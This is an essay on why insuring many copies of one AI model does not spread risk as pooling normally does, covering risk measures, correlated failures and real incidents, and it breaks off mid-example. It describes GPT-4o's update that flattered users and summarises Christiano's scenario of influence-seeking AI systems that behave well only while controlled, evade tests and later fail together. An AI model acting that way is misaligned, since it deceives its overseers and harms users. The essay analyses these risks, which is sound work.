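# Why many copies of one AI model do not spread risk: shared weights, comonotone losses and capital

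## Pooled losses, the law of large numbers and capital

Risk pooling combines many separate chances of loss, usually under one insurer, so that the total is easier to predict than any single loss. A car insurer cannot predict which of its policyholders will crash next year, but if it has enough of them, it can estimate the total cost of their crashes fairly closely. It sets premiums to match that cost and holds capital, which is its own money, for years when losses are higher than expected. This works well when policyholders' losses are largely independent of one another.

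Businesses that use AI models can also suffer losses that someone might insure, for instance when a model gives a client wrong advice. One model may run as thousands of copies, all with the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. A deployment is one use of a model, by one customer or for one task, with its own inputs and possible loss. A fleet is all the deployments that run copies of one model. The capital a fleet's insurer needs depends heavily on whether the deployments' losses are independent, as drivers' accidents mostly are.

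### How pooling works

In *Risk and Insurance*, a study note for the Society of Actuaries' examinations, Anderson and Brown (2005) give the example of a car owner who has an 80% chance of a year without an accident, a 10% chance of a repair costing 500, an 8% chance of one costing 5,000, and a 2% chance of replacing the car for 15,000. The owner's expected loss, the average of these outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 750. The standard deviation, a measure of how far outcomes typically lie from the average, is 2,442, so the expected loss is a poor guide to what one owner will lose in any given year.

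A pool of 100 such owners with independent accidents has an expected total loss of 75,000 and a standard deviation of 24,418, a tenth of the sum of the owners' separate standard deviations. The ratio of standard deviation to expected loss falls from 3.26 for one owner to 0.326 for the pool. It falls because some owners' bad luck coincides with other owners' good luck, not because anyone drives better.

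The reason lies in how variances add. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, σ². The variance of a sum of n losses is the sum of their n variances plus a covariance term for each pair, and two independent losses have a covariance of zero. For n independent losses with the same σ this leaves:

- variance of the total: nσ²
- standard deviation of the total: σ√n
- standard deviation of the average: σ√n / n = σ/√n

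An insurer that wants to halve its uncertainty about the average loss therefore needs four times as many policies. The standard deviation of the total loss grows in proportion to √n, but it shrinks relative to the expected total, which grows in proportion to n.

By the weak law of large numbers, if losses are independent and identically distributed with expected value m, then for any margin ε > 0, the probability that the average of n losses differs from m by more than ε goes to zero as n grows. When the losses have finite variance σ², this follows from Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds that probability by σ²/(nε²).

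The textbook law of large numbers assumes that losses are independent, have the same distribution and have a finite mean. The finite-mean requirement excludes some extremely heavy-tailed losses, such as those with a Cauchy distribution, where the average of a million draws varies as much as a single draw. The law can hold without full independence. Nendel (2026), in *Asymptotic Behaviour of Unexpected Losses and Risk Ratios for Co-Monotonic Alternatives*, notes that it is enough for the losses to be pairwise uncorrelated with variances under a common bound, as long as each position's share of the total weight becomes negligible as the portfolio grows. A fleet in which one customer always accounts for half the exposure fails this last condition, however many small customers join.

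Zeckhauser's introductory article *Insurance* gives the example of 100,000 people who each face an independent 1% risk of loss in a year. On average, 1,000 of them have losses, and 1,100 or more do so only one year in a thousand. With only 10,000 people, the average is 100, and losses exceed it by 10% or more in about one year in six.

### Expected loss, unexpected loss and capital

Banks do the same arithmetic with loans, and much of the vocabulary comes from their supervisors. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains the international rules for credit risk. A loan's expected loss is the probability of default, times the amount outstanding at default, times the fraction of that amount the bank fails to recover. A $200,000 loan with a 1% chance of default and a 45% loss on default has an expected loss of $900. A deployment with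 a 1% chance of losing $100,000 has an expected loss of $1,000. The Committee regards expected losses as a cost of doing business, which a bank covers through its pricing and provisions.

In some years, losses exceed the expected amount. If a portfolio with an expected loss of $1 million loses $1.8 million, the extra $0.8 million is called unexpected in everyday banking usage, even though the bank knew such years would come. It didn't know when they would come or how bad they would be. Prices can cover a little of the excess. Anderson and Brown's insurer might charge 30% above the expected claims, which brings in an extra 22,500 from the 100 car owners. That is less than one standard deviation of the claims, and the insurer must also cover its expenses from it.

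Capital absorbs the remaining peak losses, so that a bank can still repay its creditors, or an insurer its policyholders. Supervisors choose a small probability of insolvency that they will tolerate, then calculate the capital needed to meet it. Holding enough to survive the loss of the whole portfolio would be safest, but the Basel Committee rejects this as economically inefficient because such a loss is so unlikely and the money could be used productively elsewhere.

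To get that amount they need a risk measure, a rule that turns an uncertain loss into a single sum of money. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, describe it as the smallest sum that, when added to a position, makes it acceptable to the supervisor. In Nendel's theorems, the unexpected loss is the value the risk measure gives for the total loss, minus the expected total loss. If the measure gives $1.8 million for a portfolio with an expected loss of $1 million, the unexpected loss is $0.8 million, which capital has to cover.

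### Value at Risk, Expected Shortfall and coherence

The usual risk measure is Value at Risk (VaR). The 99.5% VaR is the smallest amount that losses exceed with a probability of at most 0.5%. The single deployment, with its 1% chance of losing $100,000, has a 99.5% VaR of $100,000 because the probability of a loss is above 0.5%. Its 98% VaR is zero because that probability is below 2%.

Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori (2001) point out in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* that VaR is the least one can lose in the worst cases, though people often describe it as the most. They compare two €1,000 portfolios with the same VaR. In the first, the worst 5% of outcomes are all losses of exactly €100. In the second, those losses start at €100 and have no upper limit.

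Expected Shortfall (ES) is the average loss within the worst cases, so it does differ between the two portfolios. If half of the worst 5% of outcomes are losses of €100 and half are losses of €900, VaR is €100 and ES is €500. When losses come in discrete amounts, the worst 0.5% may include only part of an outcome's probability. The exact definition in *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) then counts only that part.

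ES has a second advantage, which concerns pooling directly. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk ought to have, and called a measure with all four coherent. In terms of losses:

- A portfolio that loses at least as much as another in every scenario gets at least as high a figure.
- Doubling every loss doubles the figure.
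- Adding a certain loss of $1 million adds $1 million to it.
- The figure for two portfolios together is never higher than the sum of their separate figures. Mathematicians call this subadditivity.

VaR lacks the last property. Acerbi and colleagues show this with two bonds that never default together. Each normally pays 100, but has a 3% chance of paying 70 and a 2% chance of paying 90, so its expected payment is 98.9. Measuring losses from the expected payment, each bond has a VaR of 8.9 for the worst 5% of cases. The pair has a VaR of 27.8, above the sum of 17.8, because the chance that one of the bonds pays only 70 is 6%, above the 5% cutoff. The ES is 20.9 for each bond and 27.8 for the pair, below the sum of 41.8.

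Föllmer and Weber give a general way to construct such cases from two losses. Each loss has a probability below the threshold, but the probability that at least one occurs is not below it. For example, a deployment with a 0.4% chance of losing $100,000 has a 99.5% VaR of zero. With two independent deployments of this kind, the chance that at least one loses is nearly 0.8%, which is above the 0.5% threshold, so their combined VaR is $100,000.

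For this reason, Acerbi and Tasche decline to call VaR a risk measure at all. If a supervisor sets capital for each branch of a bank by that branch's VaR, the sum may not be enough for the whole bank. Föllmer and Weber criticize coherence too. They question the doubling property because it implies that a position a supervisor accepts stays acceptable at a million times the size. They prefer a wider class of measures that still never penalize diversification.

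Regulators have mostly stayed with VaR. The Basel credit-risk formula uses a level of 99.9%, so a bank's losses should exceed its capital about once in a thousand years. The Basel Committee chose this high level partly to allow for errors in banks' own estimates. For insurers in the European Union, the Solvency II directive requires capital equal to the VaR of the insurer's own funds at 99.5% over one year, a one-in-200-year loss. Under Article 101, reproduced in *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement* by EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, the requirement covers only unexpected losses for existing business. The global Insurance Capital Standard, for large international groups, targets the same 99.5% over a year, according to *The Standard Formula* (2025), a guide to solvency rules by the law firm Skadden. For banks' trading, however, the market-risk rules published by the Bank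 for International Settlements (BIS) require banks that use their own models to calculate ES at 97.5%.

### Ten thousand independent deployments

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 deployments. Each has a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year and otherwise loses nothing. Suppose, for now, that the losses are independent.

The expected number of losing deployments is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, so the expected total loss is $10 million. The number of losses follows a binomial distribution with variance 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 99 and a standard deviation of √99, or about 9.95 deployments. The standard deviation of the total loss is therefore about $995,000, roughly a tenth of the expected total.

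For a normal distribution, VaR is the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, and at 99.5% the multiple is 2.576. A binomial distribution with this many deployments is close to normal, which gives

100 + 2.576 × 9.95 ≈ 125.6 losses, or about $12.6 million.

The exact binomial figure is slightly higher, at 127 losses or $12.7 million, because the distribution is slightly skewed to the right and deployments come in whole numbers. So the 99.5% VaR is about $13 million, and the unexpected loss is $2.7 million.

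Stricter risk measures require little extra capital, because the total loss from independent deployments has hardly any tail beyond the threshold. The 99.5% ES is about 130 losses, or $13.0 million, and the 99.9% VaR used in the Basel credit rules is 132 losses, or $13.2 million. All 10,000 deployments could in principle lose in the same year, for a total loss of $1 billion, but the probability is 0.01^10,000, or one in 10^20,000.

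The same calculation for other fleet sizes shows what the insurer gains by growing.

| Independent deployments | Expected total | 99.5% VaR | Unexpected loss per deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $100,000 | $99,000 |
| 100 | $100,000 | $400,000 | $3,000 |
| 10,000 | $10 million | $12.7 million | $270 |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000 million | $1,025.7 million | $26 |

At a million deployments, an insurer would hold $26 of capital per deployment against a possible loss of $100,000 on each. It could write that business very cheaply if the last column were right.

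The expected totals hold however the losses are related, because expected losses always add up. The VaR figures depend entirely on the losses being independent, which can't be inferred from a single deployment's 1% chance of losing $100,000. Those two numbers give the deployment's marginal distribution, the probabilities of its own losses without regard to the others. The dependence structure describes how the losses move together, and combining it with the marginal distributions gives the joint distribution. A fleet in which one flaw sometimes affects many deployments at once can have exactly the same marginal distributions as the fleet in the table, and so can a fleet in which all 10,000 deployments lose together or not at all.

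Insurers have long known that some losses are not independent. Anderson and Brown list reasonable independence among the marks of an insurable risk, and give the example of an insurer that would not cover every store in one area against fire, because a fire could spread. Zeckhauser mentions hurricanes and epidemics. Nakano (2016), in *On a law of large numbers for insurance risks*, observes that the law cannot be applied to a loss from a single catastrophic event, and instead considers dividing such a loss among many reinsurers. The Basel credit formula also treats borrowers as dependent. In it, the risks peculiar to each borrower cancel out, leaving one common factor that affects all of them, which the Basel Committee likens to the state of the global economy.

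In those cases the insurer or supervisor can identify the fire, storm or recession beforehand, but in general the check is harder. Nendel notes that statistical estimates, credit ratings and default records usually give banks and insurers a reasonable grasp of each position's risk. But whether the law of large numbers holds depends on the joint distribution, and this is difficult to verify for a large and varied portfolio. An insurer could know that every deployment in its fleet has exactly a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss this year and still have no grounds for expecting a total near $10 million.

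## What copies of one model share and how one flaw reaches them

Pooling losses across a fleet helps an insurer with idiosyncratic losses, which have causes particular to one deployment. It does little about common shocks, which are single events, such as a flawed update, that cause losses in many deployments at once. The insurer therefore needs to know which parts of a deployment are unique to that deployment and which are shared with the rest of the fleet.

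### What a deployment's loss depends on

Write Lᵢ for the loss of deployment i over a year. It depends on five things:

- W, the weights of the model.
- Cᵢ, the deployment's instructions and tools, such as a standing prompt written by the business and access to its payment system.
- Xᵢ, the inputs that reach the deployment during the year, including users' questions and any documents or web pages it reads.
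- Uᵢ, sampling randomness. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word and a random draw picks one, so two copies with the same input can give different answers.
- Sᵢ, the stake, meaning the money or safety that depends on the output.

In symbols, Lᵢ = Sᵢ × f(W, Cᵢ, Xᵢ, Uᵢ), where f is the fraction of the stake that the deployment loses, usually zero.

W has no subscript because every copy has the same weights. The random draws are fresh for each answer, so the copies don't share them. Instructions, inputs and stakes may be partly shared. A thousand businesses may use the same customer-service application, whose maker writes their instructions and chooses their tools. Two law firms send different documents, but both may ask about a new statute in the week it takes effect. The stakes can also change together. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the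 Agent Economy*, give the example of a single appeal ruling that expands liability for AI, which would raise the exposure of many otherwise independent policyholders.

Shared weights alone do not make losses dependent. Suppose the model handles a fixed set of inputs badly, each customer has a 1% chance of sending one of them in a year, and the customers' inputs are independent. The number of deployments that suffer a loss then follows the same binomial distribution as before, although every copy has the same flaw. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat hallucination, the production of confident falsehoods, in roughly this way in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and judged hallucination insurable partly because such losses are often independent across deployments.

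That judgment depends on the 1% being accurate. If the provider changes the weights mid-year, it changes them for every customer. If the insurer has underestimated how often the model fails, it has made that mistake for every deployment, and the fleet's average loss can settle well above the expected loss however many customers join.

Some losses do not come from anything the copies share. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) mentions a subscriber to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, who ran up about $1,800 in charges over two days in March 2026 because a misconfiguration sent their usage through a metered account instead of the flat-rate subscription. In the formula, the mistake was in Cᵢ for that one subscriber, and other subscribers' bills did not change. If Anthropic had shipped that setting as a default, it would have been a common shock.

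### Ariane 5

Copies of the same system can fail together, as they did on the first Ariane 5 rocket. On 4 June 1996, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. It carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's position and motion, so that the backup could take over if the main one failed. The two had identical hardware and software.

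The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the failure to software that converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit one, which cannot hold values above 32,767. Engineers had written the code for Ariane 4, whose horizontal velocity never produced a number that large early in a flight. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity about five times as fast. The conversion failed in both units, shutting down the backup first and the main unit a fraction of a second later. With no backup to switch to, the flight computer read the main unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

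The board criticized the Ariane program's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. A second unit protects well against such failures. If each unit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down during a flight, independently of the other, both break down in one flight in a million. But a second unit adds no protection against a software fault, because both units fail whenever either does.

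Ariane's two units ran the same software and, because they were on the same rocket, received nearly the same inputs. Deployments of an AI model share the same weights but usually receive different inputs, so a flaw in the weights need not affect all of them. It can still affect many of them in one year through four routes: a flawed update, a rare trigger that many users meet in the same period, an attack that works on every copy, and the sudden withdrawal of the model. Ariane's losses occurred in the same second, but claims from AI deployments can arrive over several weeks and still count toward the same year's total.

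### A flawed update

When a provider replaces a model's weights, every deployment that runs on them changes, often within a day or two. OpenAI replaced the weights of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

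By Sunday 27 April the company knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reports 500 million active users worldwide and quotes a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announcing that free users had the old version back while paying users were still waiting. Users had the flawed version for roughly three to five days, depending on when the update and its reversal reached them.

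The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users first, and they seemed to like it. A trial like this protects a fleet only against flaws that users dislike. If users enjoy a flaw, even a trial ten times the size would only measure their approval more precisely. Some of the company's expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but no pre-launch evaluation tracked sycophancy, and the company released the update.

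So the exposure was close to simultaneous, but the harm was surely much less uniform. A flattering model could have done serious harm to someone in a mental health crisis, but it posed little risk to someone who wanted a recipe. The update changed W for everybody, but who suffered still depended on Xᵢ and Sᵢ. The episode is good evidence of how fast a flaw can spread, but OpenAI published no count of harms, so we can infer little from it about what share of deployments would have made a claim.

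### A rare trigger

A flaw can also stay hidden until users send the input that triggers it. Leung and colleagues give the example of a regression, where a new version of a model starts to hallucinate on one class of prompts. If those prompts concern a tax form that every accountant files in January, hardly any deployment loses money before January, and then a great many do. The insurer would have found no warning in its records from the previous eleven months.

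A documented case from 2026 worked like this, although the flaw was in the software around the model, not its weights. On 26 March, Anthropic changed how Claude Code handled sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. When the user returned, the software was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once, to save computing costs. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a bug cleared the reasoning again on every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive.

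The bug got through human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, partly because it appeared only in stale sessions. After users complained, Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It fixed the bug on 10 April, after 15 days. Each user encountered the bug at a different time, on returning to an idle session, so the cluster of failures spanned two weeks. Users who never left a session idle were not affected.

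### An attack that works on every copy

An attacker can trigger a shared flaw on purpose. Because the copies respond to inputs in much the same way, an attacker who finds a way around one copy's safeguards can often reuse it on the others. Security researchers call such a method a jailbreak, and they call it universal if it bypasses a model's safeguards very broadly.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) discusses the safeguards of Fable 5, one of the company's newest models at the time. Before launch, government bodies, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking these safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, but the company thought it likely that someone eventually would. Its strategy was to make such jailbreaks very expensive to produce and to monitor usage closely so that it could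 shut down a successful attack quickly.

Trout and colleagues list other attacks that could quickly affect many agents, such as poisoned training data and malicious text that one agent passes to the next. When they wrote, researchers had demonstrated such attacks only as proofs of concept, and none had caused a major loss. Trout and colleagues also mention a vulnerability that affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce, a platform for business agents, and could have leaked customers' data. They note that security researchers, not criminals, had found most of the known weaknesses.

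They think rapid patching lowers the risk, because developers rebuild large parts of the technology every few months and old weaknesses disappear with the old code. Shared weights also help, because a single update from the provider can repair every copy, just as it can break every copy. After a universal attack appears, the total loss depends on how many deployments attackers can reach before the provider fixes the flaw. If the fix takes an afternoon, few deployments may suffer losses even though every copy was vulnerable.

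### A sudden withdrawal

The last route, a government order, requires no flaw. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and a second new model, Mythos 5. The company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Some US organizations had regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

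Anthropic understood that the government was acting on a report of a jailbreak. The jailbreak it had reviewed was narrow, in its view, and essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. By that account, a weakness that had harmed hardly anyone led to an interruption for all users of a model that the company said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. An insurer that modeled jailbreaks and withdrawals as separate risks would have missed that one can lead to the other.

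Every customer lost the two models at the same time, whatever they had been using them for. Their losses must have varied a great deal, though Anthropic gave no figures. Its other models stayed available, so a business that could switch to one might have lost an hour, while a business that depended on something only Fable 5 could do might have lost nearly three weeks.

Trout and colleagues identify two things that limit correlated failures at one provider. Each provider runs several families of models, which fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup ready with another provider. The choice of backups is narrow, since three providers account for over 80% of deployments. A backup still works well against a withdrawal, which nobody can overlook, but less well against an update like GPT-4o's, because somebody has to notice the failure before switching. Trout and colleagues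 also warn that agents often fail silently, producing output that is plausible but wrong.

### Faults in servers and shared settings

Copies with identical weights can still behave differently, because their behavior also depends on the machines that run them. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chips and sells access to them directly and through Amazon's and Google's clouds. A fault in these systems leaves the weights W unchanged but changes f, the function that turns weights and inputs into results, for every request that passes through the faulty part.

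Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such faults, which overlapped in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August, when the company's systems sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August greatly increased this share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted during the episode. Some were affected much more than others, because once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-up messages were likely to go there too.

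The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests varied widely by platform, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix to its own platforms and Google's by 16 September, with Amazon's still to come.

Leung and colleagues write that an upstream failure hits every business that uses the model at the same time. That claim fits the withdrawal of Fable 5 but is too strong for the routing fault, since even in the worst hour 84% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the right servers.

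In another respect, server faults are worse than flawed weights, because they can affect several models at once. The second fault, from 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into computer code. It affected three models with different weights: Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. A customer who had spread its work across those three to avoid depending on one would have had no protection from this fault. Trout and colleagues raise the same concern about cloud computing, where three companies supply roughly 60% of what AI agents run on.

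A fault in shared instructions or settings can also affect several models. Claude Code had a second problem while the idle-session bug was still undiscovered. On 4 March, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because some users waited so long for answers that the program seemed frozen. Users could change the setting back, but most kept the default, and many felt that the agent had become less intelligent. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, then removed it four days later after broader tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for two different models.

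None of the three changes affected customers who used the same models through Anthropic's API. Both they and the Claude Code users were running models with the same weights, so a fleet defined by its weights would have included both groups, even though only the Claude Code users had a month of problems.

An insurer might not have recognized any of this as a common shock. In both accounts, Anthropic writes that the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. The 2025 faults caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which looked like random, inconsistent degradation. If a provider with full access to its own systems took weeks to find a common cause, a claims department with a few hundred files that looked unrelated would probably take longer. Until then, its records would make the copies appear more independent than they are.

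### Christiano's correlated automation failure

Well before these incidents, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a catastrophic version of simultaneous failure in the essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). In the second of its two scenarios, society hands more and more of its work to machine-learning systems, some of which come to seek influence for its own sake. While people are in control, these systems behave well because that is the best way to gain influence, and tests cannot distinguish them from systems that behave well for the intended reasons. People fix the systems that occasionally misbehave visibly, but the less obvious cases remain.

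In Christiano's scenario, society eventually depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many systems fail together. Such a failure would probably begin during a war, a serious cyberattack, a natural disaster or some other strain. A few systems go wrong, and the disruption puts others in conditions unlike those of their training, so they go wrong too. As institutions collapse, influence-seeking systems also lose their reason to cooperate with them.

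Christiano's scenario assumes that training produces many influence-seeking systems, that people fail to detect them, and that the systems' incentives are similar enough for them to turn against people at about the same time. Trout and colleagues would call much of this systemic risk, their term for losses that arise when agents interact, as opposed to losses from a single point of failure such as one provider's flawed update. The scenario does not require the systems to share weights, but shared weights would make it easier to reach, since copies of one model would presumably have the same hidden aims.

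The incidents of 2025 and 2026 are weak evidence for or against Christiano's scenario. None involved a system that was seeking influence, and in each, people noticed the problem and reversed it within days or weeks, using tools and institutions that still worked. The scenario begins when people can no longer do this. An insurer's capital would then be of little help, because it consists mostly of claims on the same economy.

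## Why a fleet's average loss need not settle at the expected loss

Insuring many copies of a model spreads risk as well as insuring many car owners does, provided the model's failure rate is fixed and known and customers' inputs arrive independently. The copies may all have the same flaw, but whether one customer encounters it then doesn't depend on whether others do. Anyone who thinks shared weights prevent pooling from spreading risk therefore has to explain what makes the losses dependent.

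Some experimental evidence supports this objection. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analyzed logs in which one small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, answered each of 500 math problems 256 times in each of five sessions. If something besides the problem itself had tied the answers in a session together, the model's success rate on a given problem would have varied between sessions by more than chance allows. They found almost no such excess variation and estimated a correlation of about 0.0007, so attempts at one problem were close to independent trials with a fixed chance of success.

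They also report much higher correlations in other logs, where two Llama 3 models attempted the problems of two math benchmarks up to 10,000 times each. The correlation between two attempts at the same randomly chosen problem was between 0.41 and 0.61, because some problems were easy for the model and others were hard. The attempts didn't influence each other, but they tended to succeed or fail together because they shared a problem, and an observer who doesn't yet know which problem it is can't tell how hard it will be.

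An insurer is in that observer's position for two reasons. In January it doesn't know which conditions, such as a new tax form, an update or an attack, will reach many deployments at once during the year. It also has only an estimate of the model's true failure rate, and any error in the estimate applies to every deployment. Either reason makes the fleet's failure rate for the year uncertain, which is enough to make the losses dependent.

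### The law of large numbers with a shared factor

Losses are exchangeable if swapping the customers' names leaves the probability of every pattern of losses unchanged. An insurer with no information to tell its deployments apart should treat their losses as exchangeable. Exchangeable losses can still be strongly dependent. For example, losses are exchangeable in a fleet where either every customer has the same loss or none has any.

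De Finetti's theorem lets us treat any infinite sequence of exchangeable losses as the result of two stages of random draws. The first draw picks a probability distribution, and each deployment's loss is then drawn independently from it. In the version given in *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020), the fraction of deployments with a given outcome also converges to that outcome's probability under the distribution picked first. De Finetti proved the theorem for yes-or-no outcomes in 1929, and *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem* (Kirsch, 2018) gives a short proof of that case.

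Let Z stand for whatever the first draw decides. For a fleet, that means the flaws in the weights and the year's shared conditions. If the losses have a finite mean, the strong law of large numbers for exchangeable sequences, one of the tools in *de Finetti's theorem and the existence of regular conditional distributions* (2023), gives

(L₁ + … + Lₙ)/n → E[L | Z].

The fleet's average loss settles at E[L | Z], the expected loss given the shared factor Z. The expected loss E[L] is the average of E[L | Z] over all possible values of Z, and the fleet's average may never come near E[L].

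*A Risk-Factor Model Foundation for Ratings-Based Bank Capital Rules* (Gordy, 2002) gives an example from lending. A borrower defaults with probability 2% in a recession, 1% in ordinary times and 0.4% in an expansion. These states have probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the borrower's overall default probability is 1.1%. A bank with a huge number of such borrowers would see a default rate close to 2%, 1% or 0.4%, depending on the economy, rather than one that settles at 1.1%.

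De Finetti's theorem applies to infinite exchangeable sequences and can fail for finite ones. Suppose two deployments bid for one contract, so exactly one loses, and each is equally likely to lose. Their losses are exchangeable, but no two-stage lottery can produce them, because a shared first draw never makes losses negatively correlated. The theorem is a reasonable approximation for a fleet that could always take on another customer.

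The deployments do not have to be alike, either. Gordy proves the same convergence for loans of different sizes and qualities if their losses are independent once the shared factors are known and each loan's share of the portfolio becomes negligible as the portfolio grows. Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, gives the exact size condition for otherwise similar loans: the sum of the squared portfolio weights must shrink to zero.

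### The variance floor and the effective number

The cost of a shared factor shows up first in the variance. Suppose each loss has variance σ² and any two losses have correlation ρ, so that their covariance is ρσ². The total has n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, counting each pair in both orders. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = (1 − ρ)σ²/n + ρσ².

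The first term goes to zero as the fleet grows. The second term, the correlation times the variance of a single loss, does not depend on n, so the variance of the average loss cannot fall below it.

The effective number is the number of independent deployments whose average would vary this much. Setting σ²/n_eff equal to the variance above gives

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which rises toward 1/ρ and never passes it. Survey statisticians have used the denominator for decades under the name of Kish's design effect, because people from one household tend to give similar answers. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives the formula for the votes of a team of AI agents, and Bay and Yearick derive it for repeated answers from one model. With ρ = 0.1, nine deployments are worth five independent ones, and no number of deployments is worth more than ten. If some pairs are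 more closely correlated than others, the formula still holds with the average correlation in place of ρ.

Even very small correlations matter a great deal at this scale. If the losses of any two deployments in the fleet of 10,000 have a correlation of 0.01, the effective number is 99, and the standard deviation of the total loss rises from about $1 million to about $10 million. Even Bay and Yearick's correlation of 0.0007, if it held for losses across a fleet, would reduce the effective number from 10,000 to 1,250.

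The effective number measures variance, but capital depends on the worst years, which can be much worse than one would expect from the variance. Vasicek considers a large loan portfolio in which each borrower has a 1% chance of default and any two borrowers' asset values have a correlation of 0.4. The standard deviation of the loss is 2.77% of the portfolio. To survive all but one year in a thousand, the lender must be able to cover a loss 11 standard deviations above the average. If losses were normally distributed, 3.1 standard deviations would be enough.

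### Nagaraj and Lee's theorem on common shocks

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, calculate the tail directly for a fleet of AI agents that share a model. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board. In their Theorem 2.4, the loss of agent i is

Lᵢ = aᵢMB + ξᵢ.

B is 1 in a year with a common shock, which has probability p, and 0 in any other year. M is the size of the shock. aᵢ is agent i's sensitivity to the shock, and these sensitivities average out to 1 across a large fleet. The idiosyncratic losses ξᵢ are independent of each other and of the shock, and they share the same distribution, with mean μ and finite variance. ES covers the worst 1 − τ of cases, so τ is 0.995 for the worst 0.5%. The theorem assumes p ≤ 1 − τ.

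The proof takes four steps:

1. Average the losses over the fleet. By the ordinary law of large numbers, the idiosyncratic part approaches μ. The shock part approaches MB, because every agent has the same B. The fleet's average loss therefore approaches MB + μ, which is M + μ in a shock year and μ in any other.
2. Check that ES follows the average to this limit. Replacing one random loss by another changes ES by at most the expected gap between them, divided by 1 − τ. The expected gap between the fleet's average and MB + μ goes to zero, so the difference in ES does too.
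3. Take out the constants. ES is coherent, so a certain loss of μ adds μ, and multiplying the shock by M multiplies its ES by M. This leaves M × ES(B) + μ.
4. Find ES(B). Since p is at most 1 − τ, all the shock years fit inside the worst 1 − τ of cases, and B is zero in the rest of them. The average of B over those cases is p/(1 − τ).

The fleet's ES per agent therefore approaches

Mp/(1 − τ) + μ,

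while the expected loss per agent is only Mp + μ. The difference, Mpτ/(1 − τ), is the unexpected loss. It doesn't contain the size of the fleet, and it is zero only if p is zero. Without the shock, ES falls all the way to μ, as it did for the car owners. If p is larger than 1 − τ, the worst cases are all shock years and the limit is M + μ.

Nagaraj and Lee present the result as a counterpart to the credit models of Vasicek and Gordy. In Vasicek's model, a borrower defaults when its assets fall too low, and every borrower's assets depend partly on one common factor, such as an economic index. Defaults are independent given that factor, so a large portfolio's average loss converges to the expected loss given the factor. Gordy extends this to mixed portfolios and shows that ES also converges. Nagaraj and Lee replace the economic factor, which varies by degree, with a flaw that either occurs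 or does not.

The mathematics is therefore long established. It is much less certain that an AI fleet meets its assumptions, and nobody can yet say with confidence what p and M are. Nagaraj and Lee describe all their parameters as illustrative and call calibration the central open problem.

### A fleet with a 0.2% shared flaw

Take the fleet of 10,000 deployments again, each with a 1% chance of losing $100,000. This time, split the 1% into two parts. With a probability of 0.2%, a shared flaw appears during the year and costs every deployment $100,000. Each deployment also has a 0.8% chance of an idiosyncratic failure that costs the same. (A deployment could suffer both in one year, but this is too rare to affect the figures.)

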